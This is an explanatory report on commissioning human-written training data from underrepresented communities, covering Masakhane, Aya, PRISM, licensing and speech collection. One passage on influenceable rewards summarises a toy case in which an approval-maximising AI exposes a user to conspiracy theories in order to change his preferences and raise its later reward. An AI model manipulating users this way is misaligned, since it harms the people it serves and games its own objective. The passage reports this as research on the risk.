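# Commissioning Human-Written Data from Underrepresented Communities

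## What is missing and what commissioned data is meant to correct

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from what people have written and from their judgments of what is good or bad. Developers take most of this material from the web, where some languages, countries and social groups are heavily represented and others are almost absent. One response to that imbalance is commissioned data, which is text, speech or ratings that people produce on request for training or testing AI.

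Much of the argument for commissioning data concerns values as well as language skills. Value data is any data from which a model learns what people approve of, believe or want, including ordinary prose, written answers and explicit ratings. The alignment target is the set of values or preferences that developers train a system to serve. Developers may choose it deliberately, but whoever happened to supply the value data also shapes it by default.

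### Where a model picks up values

Developers usually build a chat model in three stages, and value data enters at every one of them.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody marks this text as right or wrong. The model absorbs values from it much as it absorbs grammar, from regularities in how writers describe a marriage, a debt or an insult. mC4, a pretraining dataset of web pages in 101 languages, holds 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford survey of how developers build these systems. That is 4.5 million English tokens for each Javanese one, although tens of millions of people speak Javanese.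 Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little machine-readable text or speech, however many people speak it.

Some of this gap was already on the web, where an active minority writes most of the content and people from rich Western countries are heavily overrepresented in that minority. Developers then widen it when they clean the data. In the CCNet pipeline, for example, a classifier guesses the language of each page, and a small statistical model fitted to Wikipedia in that language measures how unlikely the page's text is. CCNet discards pages that score as too unlikely. This keeps text that resembles Wikipedia but tends to remove minority dialects, as well as languages that the classifier confuses with others or whose Wikipedia is too small to fit a good model. The survey also reports that related quality filters favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

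Instruction data comes next. It consists of prompts paired with good answers, which teach the pretrained model to follow requests. People wrote Databricks' Dolly-15k from scratch, but developers more often turn existing test questions into prompts by template or have a stronger model write the pairs, as Stanford researchers did with GPT-3.5 for their model Alpaca. Over half of the organisations that build instruction datasets come from the United States or China. The values in this data are less visible than those in an opinion column, but the prompts determine which topics count as normal to ask about, and the answers determine how blunt, deferential or personal a good reply should be.

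The last stage uses preference data, ratings or choices between model answers. For the dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, Peking University hired 28 annotators, whose work paired each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. Developers commonly fit such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

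If 90 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, a reward model fitted to their choices scores A higher by ln 9 (about 2.2). The scores contain no information about who the other ten raters were, or whether they all came from the same place. Further training then pushes the model towards answers like A for everyone, so the make-up of the rating pool matters a great deal.

### Why old text attracts people, and whom it leaves out

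A second problem with value data is that people now form and write down some of their opinions with the help of AI systems, and developers train later systems on the result. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this loop could entrench users' existing beliefs and displace the alternatives.

Their formal model has one AI adviser and N − 1 users, who all estimate the same unknown quantity from their own noisy observations. The adviser gives each user's estimate weight λ₁, which represents how strongly it learns from preferences. Each user gives the adviser's estimate weight λ₂, which represents trust. Both sides treat what they receive as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier contribution. Each trip round this loop therefore multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. When that product is 1 or less, new observations outweigh the recycled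 confidence and every user's estimate converges on the truth. When it exceeds 1, recycled confidence outgrows the new evidence, early errors persist, and the group settles on a false value with probability one. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 on each side are enough to cause this.

The theorem applies only where its assumptions hold. The paper points out that people trust each source less as a group grows, and that fact-checking and AI abilities that come from a source other than human opinion work against lock-in. Its field evidence is suggestive. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models, the range of concepts in users' messages fell abruptly after some new releases and stayed lower, while in other cases it rose. What people type to a chatbot is a loose proxy for what they believe, and a new release can also change who uses the product and for what.

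Anyone who takes the loop seriously will look for value data that no AI system can have influenced, meaning data from people whose λ₂ was zero in the notation above. Text from before chatbots spread fits that description. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines a similar idea for a single person. In its toy case, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 by Bob's original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by the preferences of the conspiracy theorist he has become. A system that maximises Bob's approval at each moment will therefore convert him whenever it has more than two steps. If the system scores everything by Bob's initial preferences, it leaves him alone.

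If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when his preferences are measured, the same rule has the system feed him conspiracies indefinitely, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. Their analysis covers only individuals, but the problem seems to extend to societies, since a target fixed at any date keeps the errors of that date. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related objection that people partly build their preferences through interaction, so a snapshot may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. One way around this is for AI systems to learn to emulate the process by which human morality has improved, as Qiu, Zhang and colleagues propose in *ProgressGym*, but that still requires a long written record.

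The training data of the model talkie gives an idea of how much text of certain human origin exists, and whose it is. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained it on 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law published before 1931. They built it mainly to study how models generalise and forecast, and nobody has proposed it as an alignment target. It is about as clean a case of human-only pretraining as anyone has produced, but the team used Claude models in the later training stages and concedes that this shaped its behaviour anachronistically. They used primarily English sources because checking the material takes deep familiarity with it.

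Other languages can supply such a corpus if they have a large printed archive. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) assembles 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, a small fraction of talkie's total even allowing for the difference between words and tokens. Scanning also makes old texts less useful for training. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from conventional machine transcriptions of old texts as from human transcriptions, though simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to 70%. A language with a few thousand surviving pages, or with a mainly oral literature, cannot build a comparable corpus this way.

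A later cutoff, say the end of 2022, would let in far more people, since by then the web had drawn in many who never published a book, but it would also bring back the web's skew. With either cutoff, a rule that admits only old human text admits mainly the people whom existing text already records well. If the weights in the lock-in model may differ between people, members of a group that wrote little have a λ₁ near zero, because almost nothing they believe reaches the training data. Their λ₂ can be as high as anyone's once they start using chatbots, so the models influence them while they hardly influence the models. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes the same tendency from the data side, with models mirroring the dominant languages, cultures and ideologies in their training text and a feedback loop making that imbalance worse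 over time.

Commissioning gives more weight to groups that archives can't adequately represent, and it lets them state the values they hold now instead of those printed in their great-grandparents' newspapers. But new writing lacks the guarantee that older archives provide of predating chatbots. A contributor may have had a chatbot draft the answer, or may have formed the opinion in conversation with one. Someone has to check for chatbot drafting, but the influence on opinion is harder to find, and possibly no check will detect it.

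Three projects are the main examples of how to commission data from underrepresented communities. Masakhane is a grassroots network of researchers and speakers who build language resources for African languages. For *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus et al., 2024), fluent speakers wrote and edited prompts and answers in 65 languages. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries held live conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies.

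### Three meanings of "underrepresented"

People use the word for at least three different shortages, and a project can fix one without touching the rest.

A language is underrepresented when there is little text or speech in it, as with Javanese in mC4. A country or culture is underrepresented when few of the people behind the data live there or share its norms, whatever language they write in. Nigerians' views on family duty can be missing from English data even though English has more data than any other language. A demographic group is underrepresented within a country when most of the data comes from people there of another age, sex, class or ethnicity. OpenAssistant Conversations, a crowdsourced preference dataset from 2022 and 2023, drew on more than 13,000 volunteers and 35 languages, yet Ziems and colleagues report that 89.1% of its annotators identified as male and that their median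 age was 26. Dialect belongs partly to the language sense and partly to the demographic sense, since a filter that mishandles African American English removes both the dialect and its speakers from the data.

Aya greatly improved language coverage but did less to correct gaps in country and demographic representation. It contains 204,114 prompt-and-answer pairs in 65 languages, only about 2% of them in English, and was built when almost all instruction data was English. Its 2,997 registered users lived in 119 countries, but Afghanistan, Bulgaria, Kuwait and Tajikistan each had only one, and one person can hardly represent a national culture. The old demographic pattern also persisted, with 68.1% of users identifying as male and more than two-thirds aged between 18 and 35. These shares count registrations, so the mix could be better or worse when weighted by how much each person wrote. PRISM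 has roughly the opposite profile. It recruited widely by country and matched its British and American samples to simplified census figures, but everyone in it spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues say that the sample as a whole still skews White, Western and educated.

### Matching the data to the gap

Translating existing English data is cheaper than commissioning new data, but Singh and colleagues argue that translation introduces its own biases and often fails to reflect the cultural context of the people who will use the data. For example, a question about filing an American tax return remains specific to the United States even when it is translated perfectly. The kind of data to commission instead depends on what the model lacks.

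| What the model lacks | How the lack shows | Data to commission | Stage it mainly feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability in the language | Garbled or very limited output; confusion with related languages | Collections of text and speech | Pretraining |
| Topics and manners | Fluent answers that assume foreign customs, or read like translations | Prompts and answers that speakers write themselves | Instruction training |
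| Judgements | Relevant, well-written answers that favour what people elsewhere approve of | Ratings of, or choices between, model answers | Preference training |

The rows overlap, since a good text collection also contains topics and opinions, but they have a rough order. A person can rate two answers in Wolof only if some model can already write two passable ones, so a commissioner who starts with ratings for a language the model barely handles will mostly collect complaints about grammar. That may be one reason the groups least represented in preference data are the hardest to add to it.

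Four tests determine whether a dataset has served its purpose. Scale and cost come first, because no commission can produce enough data to close a gap of 4.5 million to one. The practical questions are how little data is enough for a stated purpose and how much the contributors' time costs.

Representativeness concerns whom the contributors can stand for on each of the three lines above. Published practice gives little guidance on how to judge this. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes research on value alignment for rarely trying to define values. Without a definition, it is hard to say whose values a group of contributors was meant to supply, or whether the group supplied them.

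Commissioned data should also be free of AI-assisted contributions, meaning submissions that people present as their own although a language model or translation system wrote, translated or chose all or part of them. Otherwise, the commission has paid for more of the views it set out to supplement. The risk may be especially high in low-resource languages, because few reviewers can recognise machine-written text in them.

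The remaining test is whether the data changes the model. Ample, representative, human-written data can still have little effect, particularly when developers add it at one stage and then continue training on ordinary material. Ziems and colleagues note that the later stages can flatten how a model portrays social groups, and researchers have measured a decline in cultural content as training proceeds. A commissioner therefore has to compare the model's answers before and after training on the new data, using questions that the contributors' communities would consider fair.

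## Building text and speech collections with language communities

When a model can barely write a language, commissioning starts with basic text and speech in that language. Speakers write, translate or label the text and record the speech. Developers use this material for pretraining or to build transcription and translation systems. Only some of it is value data. Most projects follow similar steps, and the early steps are the hardest to redo.

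### From finding speakers to release

*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the South African company Lelapa AI and its partner Way With Words built ViXSD, a small dataset with ten hours of read speech in isiXhosa, a language with about 8 million native speakers. The dataset is a convenient example because its makers published most of their choices.

They first recruited speakers through existing networks of recording and transcription contractors and through a form open to anyone interested. Applicants had to be native speakers living in South Africa who could record themselves reading, and a phone was enough if the sound was good. Four men and four women took part. Recruiting through contractors is quick, but it favours people who already do this kind of work, and all eight had studied beyond secondary school.

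Larger projects also need a local lead for each language. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) points out that curators from outside a society often cannot find sources or translators there, or check the text they receive, so errors in spelling and sentence matching go unnoticed. For *MasakhaNER 2.0*, Adelani, Neubig and colleagues (2022) recruited a coordinator for each of their 20 languages. Each coordinator labelled 100 English sentences, which the organisers checked, and then trained three native speakers to label sentences in their own language.

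Next, the project and its contributors have to agree what it will collect and who will own the result. Contributors need to know who may use the material, for what, and whether anyone will profit from it. If they ask about withdrawing later, the project can promise to delete a recording from its own copy, but not from copies that others have downloaded or from a model that someone has already trained. In speech collections, a voice can also identify its speaker. ViXSD replaces names with numbers, but this gives limited protection because there are eight speakers and the release includes each one's age range, education and location.

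If a project settles ownership only at the end, its work can be wasted. Rajab and colleagues describe a project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. The team never released the sentences because there was no licence suited to African data that would benefit the people who made them.

The third decision is what people will read, translate or respond to. The ViXSD team cut articles from the South African government magazine *Vuk'uzenzele* into passages of 90 to 120 words, short enough to record comfortably on a phone. Existing text is cheap and saves contributors from thinking of something to say, but it fixes the topics and opinions in advance.

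Recording then needs a trial run. Each ViXSD speaker sent a sample and got individual feedback on background noise, fluency and pace. Some speakers read numbers in English by default, so the team told them to use isiXhosa numerals. That instruction preserves forms that may be dying out, but it also means the dataset partly reflects how the team thinks people should speak isiXhosa.

Read speech comes with a transcript, but someone has to transcribe spontaneous speech, and the transcribers first have to agree on spelling. Written sources can also need correction. The Yoruba news that Adelani and colleagues collected for MasakhaNER 2.0 lacked the marks that show tone and distinguish some letters, so native speakers added them by hand.

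Other speakers then review the work. Several people label the same items, and the project measures how often they agree. A second or third speaker usually approves or rejects each translation or recording.

Dataset makers normally release separate parts for training and testing. The ViXSD team put different speakers in each part, so models trained on the dataset are tested on new voices. A speech recogniser that Meta had already trained on many languages made about 36 errors per 100 words on the test recordings. After further training on ViXSD, it made about 31. The test recordings contain 40 minutes of speech from two people, so the improvement could easily be larger or smaller for other speakers.

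### Masakhane's volunteers

Masakhane grew out of demand at an African machine learning school, the Deep Learning Indaba, and recruited more members through meetups, universities, Twitter and press coverage. Its founders saw the shortage of data and the shortage of African researchers as one problem. In one year, five of the 2,695 author affiliations at the five main language technology conferences were African. In May 2020, Igbo, with about 27 million speakers, had 1,487 Wikipedia articles, and Luo, with 4.2 million, had none.

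Nekoto and colleagues call their method participatory research. Anyone could join Masakhane without qualifications and move between roles, whereas in ordinary crowdsourcing people supply data for a study that others have designed. A person who came to get schoolbooks translated might end up training the translation model. The group met online every week and voted on its agendas. Tutorials showed members how to train a model on Google's Colab service, so they did not need a powerful computer. Within a year, more than 400 people from at least 20 countries had taken part.

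Their 2020 paper includes 46 benchmarks, each with a trained model and a test set for comparing later systems. They cover translation from English into 39 African languages, from French into two more, and from three languages into English. The 33 members who built the benchmarks chose the languages they cared about. For most of these languages, the main training text was JW300, a collection of translated Jehovah's Witnesses publications, because little else existed in so many languages.

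The group then tested whether models trained on religious text could translate other kinds of text. Eleven volunteers, often with help from family and friends, corrected 707 machine translations in nine languages within ten days. The sentences came from a COVID-19 survey and from TED talks. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation overlaps with a reference, had been 23 for Nigerian Pidgin on JW300 and fell to 3 on the survey. For Igbo it fell from 35 to 12. These drops are more striking because each reference was a volunteer's correction of the model's own output, which would normally stay close to it. The Yoruba score rose from 39 to 86, which could mean that the model was good or the corrector lenient. When two people corrected the same Hausa translations, the resulting sentence scores correlated only moderately, at 0.56.

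Some Masakhane members also collected material themselves. Nigerian participants translated their own writing, including personal religious stories and undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. In Namibia, a member held sessions with Damara speakers to gather and translate phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. These collections were a small part of Masakhane's output, but they are probably the closest thing in the paper to value data.

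### What the later datasets contain, and how far their makers agreed

Masakhane's next datasets mostly consist of labels on existing text. For the first MasakhaNER dataset (Adelani, Abbott and colleagues, *MasakhaNER*, 2021), unpaid volunteers marked the people, places, organisations and dates in news text in ten languages, a task called named entity recognition. The volunteers became co-authors of the paper. For *MasakhaNEWS* (2023), volunteers sorted news articles by topic. For *MasakhaPOS* (2023), paid annotators labelled each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb.

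| Dataset | Size | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MasakhaNER | 10 languages, 921 to 3,190 sentences each | 2 to 6 per language, unpaid | 0.96 to 1.0 on entities, after discussion |
| MasakhaNER 2.0 | 20 languages, about 4,800 to 11,000 sentences each | 3 per language and a coordinator, paid | 0.91 to 1.0 on entities, after discussion |
| MasakhaNEWS | 72 to 500 articles per topic in each African language | Volunteers, only one for some languages | "Moderate to perfect" |
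| MasakhaPOS | 20 languages | Paid annotators | Of 13 languages scored, above 75% of sentences in 7 and below 50% in 4 |

The three agreement figures that are not percentages are Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The MasakhaNER teams measured agreement after annotators had discussed their differences, so the figures do not show that the task is easy. In the first MasakhaNER, four languages reached 1.0, and in all four the two people labelling each word had been told to settle conflicts between themselves. In MasakhaNER 2.0, agreement for Nigerian Pidgin rose from 0.65 to 0.97 after the coordinator talked through the disagreements.

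Annotators agreed less in later Yoruba work without that discussion. The three annotators for *YoNER* (2026) labelled every sentence independently. Their agreement was 0.71 to 0.88 on whether a word belonged to a name, and much lower on where each name began and ended. The corresponding Yoruba figures in the first MasakhaNER were 0.99 and 0.96.

*MasakhaPOS* also suggests how much annotators differ when they work alone. Seven of its 20 language teams met on calls or in person to agree on the label for every word. In the other 13, annotators worked individually and discussed only the sentences on which they disagreed. Before discussion, seven of those 13 teams agreed on more than 75% of sentences, but four agreed on fewer than half. The final labels aren't necessarily wrong, since discussion probably corrected many mistakes. But a commissioner who wants to know how reliable the annotators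 are should ask for the agreement rate from before they discussed their labels.

*IrokoBench* (2024) includes AfriMMLU, a set of 608 school-style multiple-choice knowledge questions that people translated into 17 African languages. Because the questions are the same in every language, researchers can compare a model's performance across languages, which separately written tests would not allow.

### From volunteers to funded calls

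Unpaid co-authorship suits researchers, who can use the publication, better than it suits most speakers. Masakhane's later projects paid annotators, and the network now has an institution that distributes money, the Masakhane African Languages Hub. The hub, which the Masakhane Research Foundation anchors, has a five-year programme for data, research and applications in more than 50 languages. Its stated goal is to reach one billion Africans by 2029.

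The Hub called for proposals covering 50 languages, due by 25 January 2026, after a 2025 pilot drew 93 applications from 22 countries. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* lists three parts of the call: voice data for speech recognition in 18 languages, with attention to gender balance; studies of how AI performs in real African settings; and combined image, text and speech data for 40 languages. According to ITWeb's *Masakhane initiative to tackle Africa's digital language gap*, applicants had to be non-profits, social enterprises or research organisations based or present in Africa, and to explain how they would share what they built.

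A second call, LINGUA Africa, brought in the Gates Foundation, Google.org and Microsoft's AI for Good Lab as partners. It drew more than 800 applications from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa, and the Hub announced 26 awards at the Deep Learning Indaba in Lagos in August 2026, as Brittle Paper (2026) reported. Some winners receive money and computing time, and others receive only computing time.

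The winning projects in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages. Arusha Technical College will build an open resource for Tanzanian Sign Language. HausaNLP, in Nigeria, will adapt speech models to four Hausa dialects, and Makerere University in Uganda will record maternal and child health speech in five languages. The Newsroom Corpus, led from South Africa, plans to use community media as an ongoing source of data in seven languages.

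The list also indicates what funders currently want. Ten of the 26 titles mention health or medicine, and others concern farming, law or schooling. Only one project, a speech corpus for three languages of the Cameroonian Grassfields, is described as rich in culture. Five of the recipients are based outside Africa, in the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates. Clinic conversations may well reveal how people talk about illness, shame or family duty, but funders will judge the collection by whether it helps nurses.

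### When speakers do not come forward

Unlike Masakhane, Awal, a platform for Tamazight (also known as Berber), did not have enough contributors who were prepared to write in the language. More than 40 million people speak Tamazight, mainly in North Africa. Three organisations in Catalonia, home to over 100,000 speakers, launched Awal in 2024. Contributors translate sentences into or out of Tamazight and earn points for every character they type. A translation is validated once two other users approve it.

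Öktem and Boudichat (2025) report in *Awal* that after 18 months the platform had 286 registered users, of whom 66 had contributed. They had supplied 6,421 translations, and reviewers had validated 2,182 of them, or 34%. More than 3,500 sentences, over half the total, came from a single launch weekend. The speech collection, run through Mozilla's Common Voice, had gathered three hours of recordings.

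Promoters and contributors explained much of this in interviews. Fluent speakers did not trust their own writing. Most had never learned Tifinagh, the official script in Morocco, and even people who wrote to relatives every day in Tamazight, using Latin letters, thought their spelling unfit for a permanent record. People also disagreed over dialect. Many speakers in the diaspora do not know the Moroccan standard, while academics advised against using dialect labels. Since most of the publicity was in Catalan, it reached few people in Morocco, Belgium or France.

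Linguists, activists and academics produced most of the data, and Öktem and Boudichat recommend concentrating on them. That would yield more sentences, but from a narrower and less typical group. It would also do little to reduce the review backlog unless these experts are willing to check one another's work. Human correction may not improve a text, either. El Oirghi, Gwadabe and Carpuat compared machine translations with versions that Wikipedia editors had corrected (in Chimoto, Lignos and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 7th Workshop on African Natural Language Processing (AfricaNLP 2026)*). In three of five African languages, native speakers mostly preferred the uncorrected version.

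Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, already had listeners who knew and trusted it when it invited community groups to compete at recording phrases in Māori. Reading a sentence aloud takes less effort than composing or translating one. In India, the research group AI4Bharat put more emphasis on unscripted speech for its IndicVoices collection, in which people across the country answered questions and held conversations.

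### Why speech matters for languages people seldom write

Awal's trouble with writing is common. In Senegal, French has long been the language of schooling, so whole generations have learned to write only in French. Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues (2026) note in *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* that few speakers follow the official spelling of the national languages, so the text on social media is highly inconsistent. People speak Joola on local radio but rarely write it. A search for existing text in such a language finds very little, and asking people to write produces data from the small minority who feel able to.

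The choice of script also excludes some writers. Several Senegalese languages have a second written tradition, Ajami, which uses Arabic letters. People who went to Quranic school and cannot read French use it, largely for religion and traditional medicine, while digital platforms use Latin letters. A project that accepts only Latin text therefore misses much of the writing on these subjects and the people who write it. Speech recordings avoid this problem because readers of either script can contribute.

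Collecting speech can also bring in people whom text platforms miss. Öktem and Boudichat observed that older women in the diaspora spoke purer dialect than younger people, and these women probably aren't the ones entering translations on a website. Awal's founders now want the platform to accept audio.

Spontaneous speech costs more to transcribe than read speech, but it records how people talk and what they choose to talk about. In the workshop volume edited by Chimoto and colleagues, Leventhal, Diarra and colleagues describe collecting 612 hours of spontaneous speech in the field in Bambara, the most widely spoken language of Mali. In a second project, they took 160 hours from Malian radio archives, leaving in the interruptions, background noise and switches into other languages. Training existing speech recognisers on about 33 human-checked hours of this radio speech cut the word error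 rate from 44% to 37% on one test and from 36% to 32% on another.

Speech recordings are only a partial substitute for text if the aim is to change a chatbot. A speech recogniser learns to match sounds to spellings and retains almost nothing of the speakers' opinions. Those opinions can influence a language model only if a developer transcribes the recordings and adds the transcripts to the model's training text. A recogniser is still useful to someone who wants data about values, because it makes transcribing years of radio discussion or oral history feasible.

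### Open licences and community control

A licence states what other people may do with the data. It is separate from consent, since a contributor can agree to be recorded for one purpose and then find that the licence allows many others.

Open licences, such as Creative Commons Attribution, which requires only credit, let anyone use the material. Researchers can check the data, merge it with other collections and keep working on it after the original project ends. Open release also creates the fewest obstacles to improving how widely used models handle a language.

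Rajab and colleagues argue that open licences assume all users have roughly equal means. A large foreign company has the computers and staff to profit from an African dataset, but a start-up in the contributors' own country may not. They do not favour the usual proprietary alternative either, because a paywall shuts out the same start-up and prevents outsiders from checking the data.

Under their Esethu licence, anyone may use ViXSD for research and other non-commercial purposes if they give credit and release adaptations on the same terms. Commercial users need a separate agreement and must pay a fee, which is waived for African entities. All proceeds must fund more data in isiXhosa or another African language. The team counts a company as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it is based elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African.

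This licence drew on two earlier models. The first, the Nwulite Obodo licence, which Okorie, Omino and colleagues drafted for African datasets, places fewer demands on users in developing countries than on others. The second was Māori data sovereignty licensing. Te Hiku Media's licence is named after kaitiakitanga, the Māori idea of guardianship. Under it, the broadcaster is the data's guardian, not its owner, and benefits should go back to the people the data came from. Anyone who wants to use the material has to ask Te Hiku, so the community can judge each use.

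These protections limit reuse. Each negotiation takes time, and a developer assembling data for hundreds of languages may leave out those that require one. Terms that require adaptations to carry the same licence can make it impossible to merge two collections whose licences conflict. The terms are also hard to enforce, because a community may never learn that a company has trained a model on its recordings. For value data, fees fall on the companies a commissioner most wants to reach, since the models whose judgements it most wants to change belong mainly to American and Chinese companies, which are the users that have to pay.

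The promised benefits are also uncertain. Rajab and colleagues project that licence income could expand ViXSD from 10 hours to 893 within a year, but their stated assumptions do not seem to produce that figure. They assume monthly income starts at 1% of the original creation cost and rises by 20% each quarter. Over twelve months this adds up to about 16% of the original cost, enough for fewer than two extra hours at the original cost per hour.

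Still, the Oshindonga sentences show that an open licence is not always realistic. If contributors will not agree to unrestricted use, controlled release is the only way to make the data available. The case for restrictions is weaker when contributors are content with open release and the main aim is to influence general-purpose models.

### Whose judgements end up in the data

All text reflects somebody's choices, so these collections do contain values. Whether they are the values of the people who contributed is less clear.

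In the first MasakhaNER, the text for five of the ten languages came entirely from British, American or German public broadcasters (the BBC, Voice of America and Deutsche Welle). African journalists may well have written the articles, but foreign institutions set the editorial line. For 11 of the 20 languages in MasakhaNER 2.0, Adelani and colleagues could not find enough original news, so they used translations of English and French articles. The annotators contributed labels, such as marking "Kano" as a place, which don't show what anyone approves of.

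MasakhaNEWS took six of its topics from the BBC's English news categories and added religion because African news sites cover it so often, a small example of local priorities changing a dataset. AfriMMLU translated questions that students in the United States had gathered from free online sources. The translators changed the language but not the knowledge being tested. About half of Awal's translations pair Tamazight with Catalan or Spanish, often starting from a sentence that the platform picked at random. ViXSD recorded eight people reading a government magazine aloud, so it captures their accents but few of their opinions.

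JW300, by contrast, is full of one religious movement's judgements about family, death and duty. For some African languages, it supplied most of the text used to train early translation models.

Funding a language collection is weak evidence that a model will learn the values of the language's speakers. The people who built these datasets tested them on translation quality, transcription errors and labelling accuracy, and a model can improve on all three without changing what it recommends. Supporters of language collections can still reasonably argue that ratings can't be collected without this data.

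The Damara songs and prayers and the Nigerian members' own religious stories are more promising, because they show what people care about in words they chose. So do proverbs, and Abolade, in the same workshop volume, recorded six hours of them in Yoruba to test speech recognisers. Ordinary conversation would add views that no editor had selected, including ugly ones. Another paper in that volume found that Nigerian Pidgin appears disproportionately often in hateful posts on Twitter and Instagram, especially those against Hausa people, women and LGBTQ+ people. Whether a commissioner filters out such posts or keeps them, the decision is one about values.

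Collecting judgements would also require a different kind of review. The MasakhaNER workshops brought annotators to near-perfect agreement, which makes sense for deciding whether a word is a name. But if the question is whether an adult son should obey his father, a discussion that brings everyone to the same answer removes the variation the commissioner is paying to find.

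## Having speakers write prompts and answers

Contributors have much more room for their own opinions when they write prompts and answers than when they label place names or read a magazine aloud. Commissioning such pairs can therefore improve a model's command of a language and also give it some of the speakers' values.

When it appeared in February 2024, the Aya Dataset was the largest human-made multilingual collection of prompts and answers. Cohere For AI, the non-profit research arm of the AI company Cohere, ran the project, and volunteers produced the 204,114 pairs over eight months in 2023. Aya is now also the name of a series of models, which Cohere Labs' *Unlocking AI's potential, one language at a time* presents as a continuation of the same work.

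### Recruiting and supporting volunteers

Singh and colleagues started with the 101 languages covered by Google's mT5 model, but their platform also let people contribute in other languages. Wolof was not on the list, but enough speakers contributed for it to be included in the dataset. Dozens of the listed languages received fewer than the 50 contributions the team required for inclusion.

Six volunteer regional leads ran the recruiting with 84 "language ambassadors", who had to be native speakers. The ambassadors found contributors, chose source material and looked for faults that only speakers of the language would notice. At a weekly introduction, newcomers saw good and bad examples and then submitted their first prompts and answers while someone was there to answer questions.

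Small technical choices affected who could take part. At first, volunteers had to sign in through Discord, a chat service that is inaccessible or little used in some countries. After the team added Google accounts, registrations jumped in several new countries. About 46% of users worked in a phone browser, so a desktop-only platform would have excluded many of them.

### Writing, editing and rating

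Volunteers could write a new prompt-and-answer pair, edit an existing one or rate someone else's edit. The guidelines called for correct grammar, a clear request and a correct answer in full sentences. They barred text from other language models in newly written pairs.

Editing, or re-annotation, improved existing data and also taught newcomers what an instruction pair looks like. The platform offered four kinds of pair to edit:

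- pairs that other volunteers had written
- pairs from xP3, an earlier multilingual instruction set
- existing datasets that people had turned into prompts with templates
- machine translations

For the translations, the team ran 19 public datasets through NLLB, a translation model from Meta, and loaded about a million pairs. Editors gave each pair a thumbs up or down and improved it if they thought it needed work.

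Another volunteer then compared the original and edited versions of the pair and rated the change from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no noticeable difference. Anyone who gave a rating below 5 could edit the pair again.

This review was looser than the one in Masakhane's labelling projects, because nobody had to settle on one answer. When an editor rewrote a volunteer's pair, the dataset kept the original and added the new version if the changes were large enough. If two Hausa speakers disagree about what a son owes his father, the dataset can keep both answers, which suits data about values well. The released files have no field linking the two versions, though, so a researcher studying such disagreements would have to match them by wording.

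Raters also saw the editor's name. In a small group of volunteers who meet online every week, that probably makes people kinder to one another's work.

### What the points rewarded

Aya's volunteers were unpaid, and the project used a game-like system to motivate them. They earned two points for writing a new prompt-answer pair and up to three for editing an existing one, with one point each for rating it, changing the prompt and changing the answer. A public leaderboard ranked people by day, by week and overall, and a bot on the project's Discord server named the top ten contributors each day. People who reached 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions received certificates and Aya clothing.

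Points of this kind reward volume, and a contributor could earn more by touching up both halves of someone else's pair than by composing a new one. Halfway through the project, the team therefore introduced a quality measure, the Aya Score:

Aya Score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + (T₊ / T) × C

E is the number of pairs a person has edited, and Q is the average rating that other volunteers gave those edits. C is the number of pairs the person has written from scratch. T is how many of those new pairs have received a vote, and T₊ is how many of the votes were positive.

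For example, someone might have 100 edits rated 4.5 on average and 100 new pairs, of which reviewers liked 80%. The edits contribute (4.5 − 3) × 100 = 150 and the new pairs 0.8 × 100 = 80, for a score of 230. If raters had seen no difference in the edits, Q would be 3 and the edits would add nothing, so pointless changes are no longer rewarded. But the score still grows with volume, and it favours editing more strongly than the points did, because a perfect edit is worth 2 and a perfect new pair only 1.

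After the score was introduced, volunteers submitted more new pairs and more edits, and their answers became much longer. Singh and colleagues credit the score for these changes, but they had no comparison group. The score also came with guidance to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, which could explain the longer answers even if the leaderboard had no effect.

One aim was to get longer answers, because the team wanted models to produce fluent, extended text. Across the project, editing lengthened answers by 25% on average, and by 40% when the prompt-answer pair came from another volunteer. Volunteers approved of longer pairs somewhat more often, but the correlation was only 0.27.

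Answer length also varies widely between languages. In the dataset, Yoruba answers are on average about 26 times as long as their prompts, while Japanese answers are 31% shorter than theirs. The difference may partly reflect how speakers like to be answered, or just the habits of a few very active contributors and the kinds of task they chose. Either way, asking for paragraphs in every language settles part of what counts as a good answer before speakers have written any.

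### Where the 204,114 pairs came from

| Origin | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 138,844 | 68.0% |
| Edits of those pairs | 43,641 | 21.4% |
| Edits of templated datasets | 11,013 | 5.4% |
| Edits of machine translations | 7,757 | 3.8% |
| Edits of xP3 | 2,859 | 1.4% |

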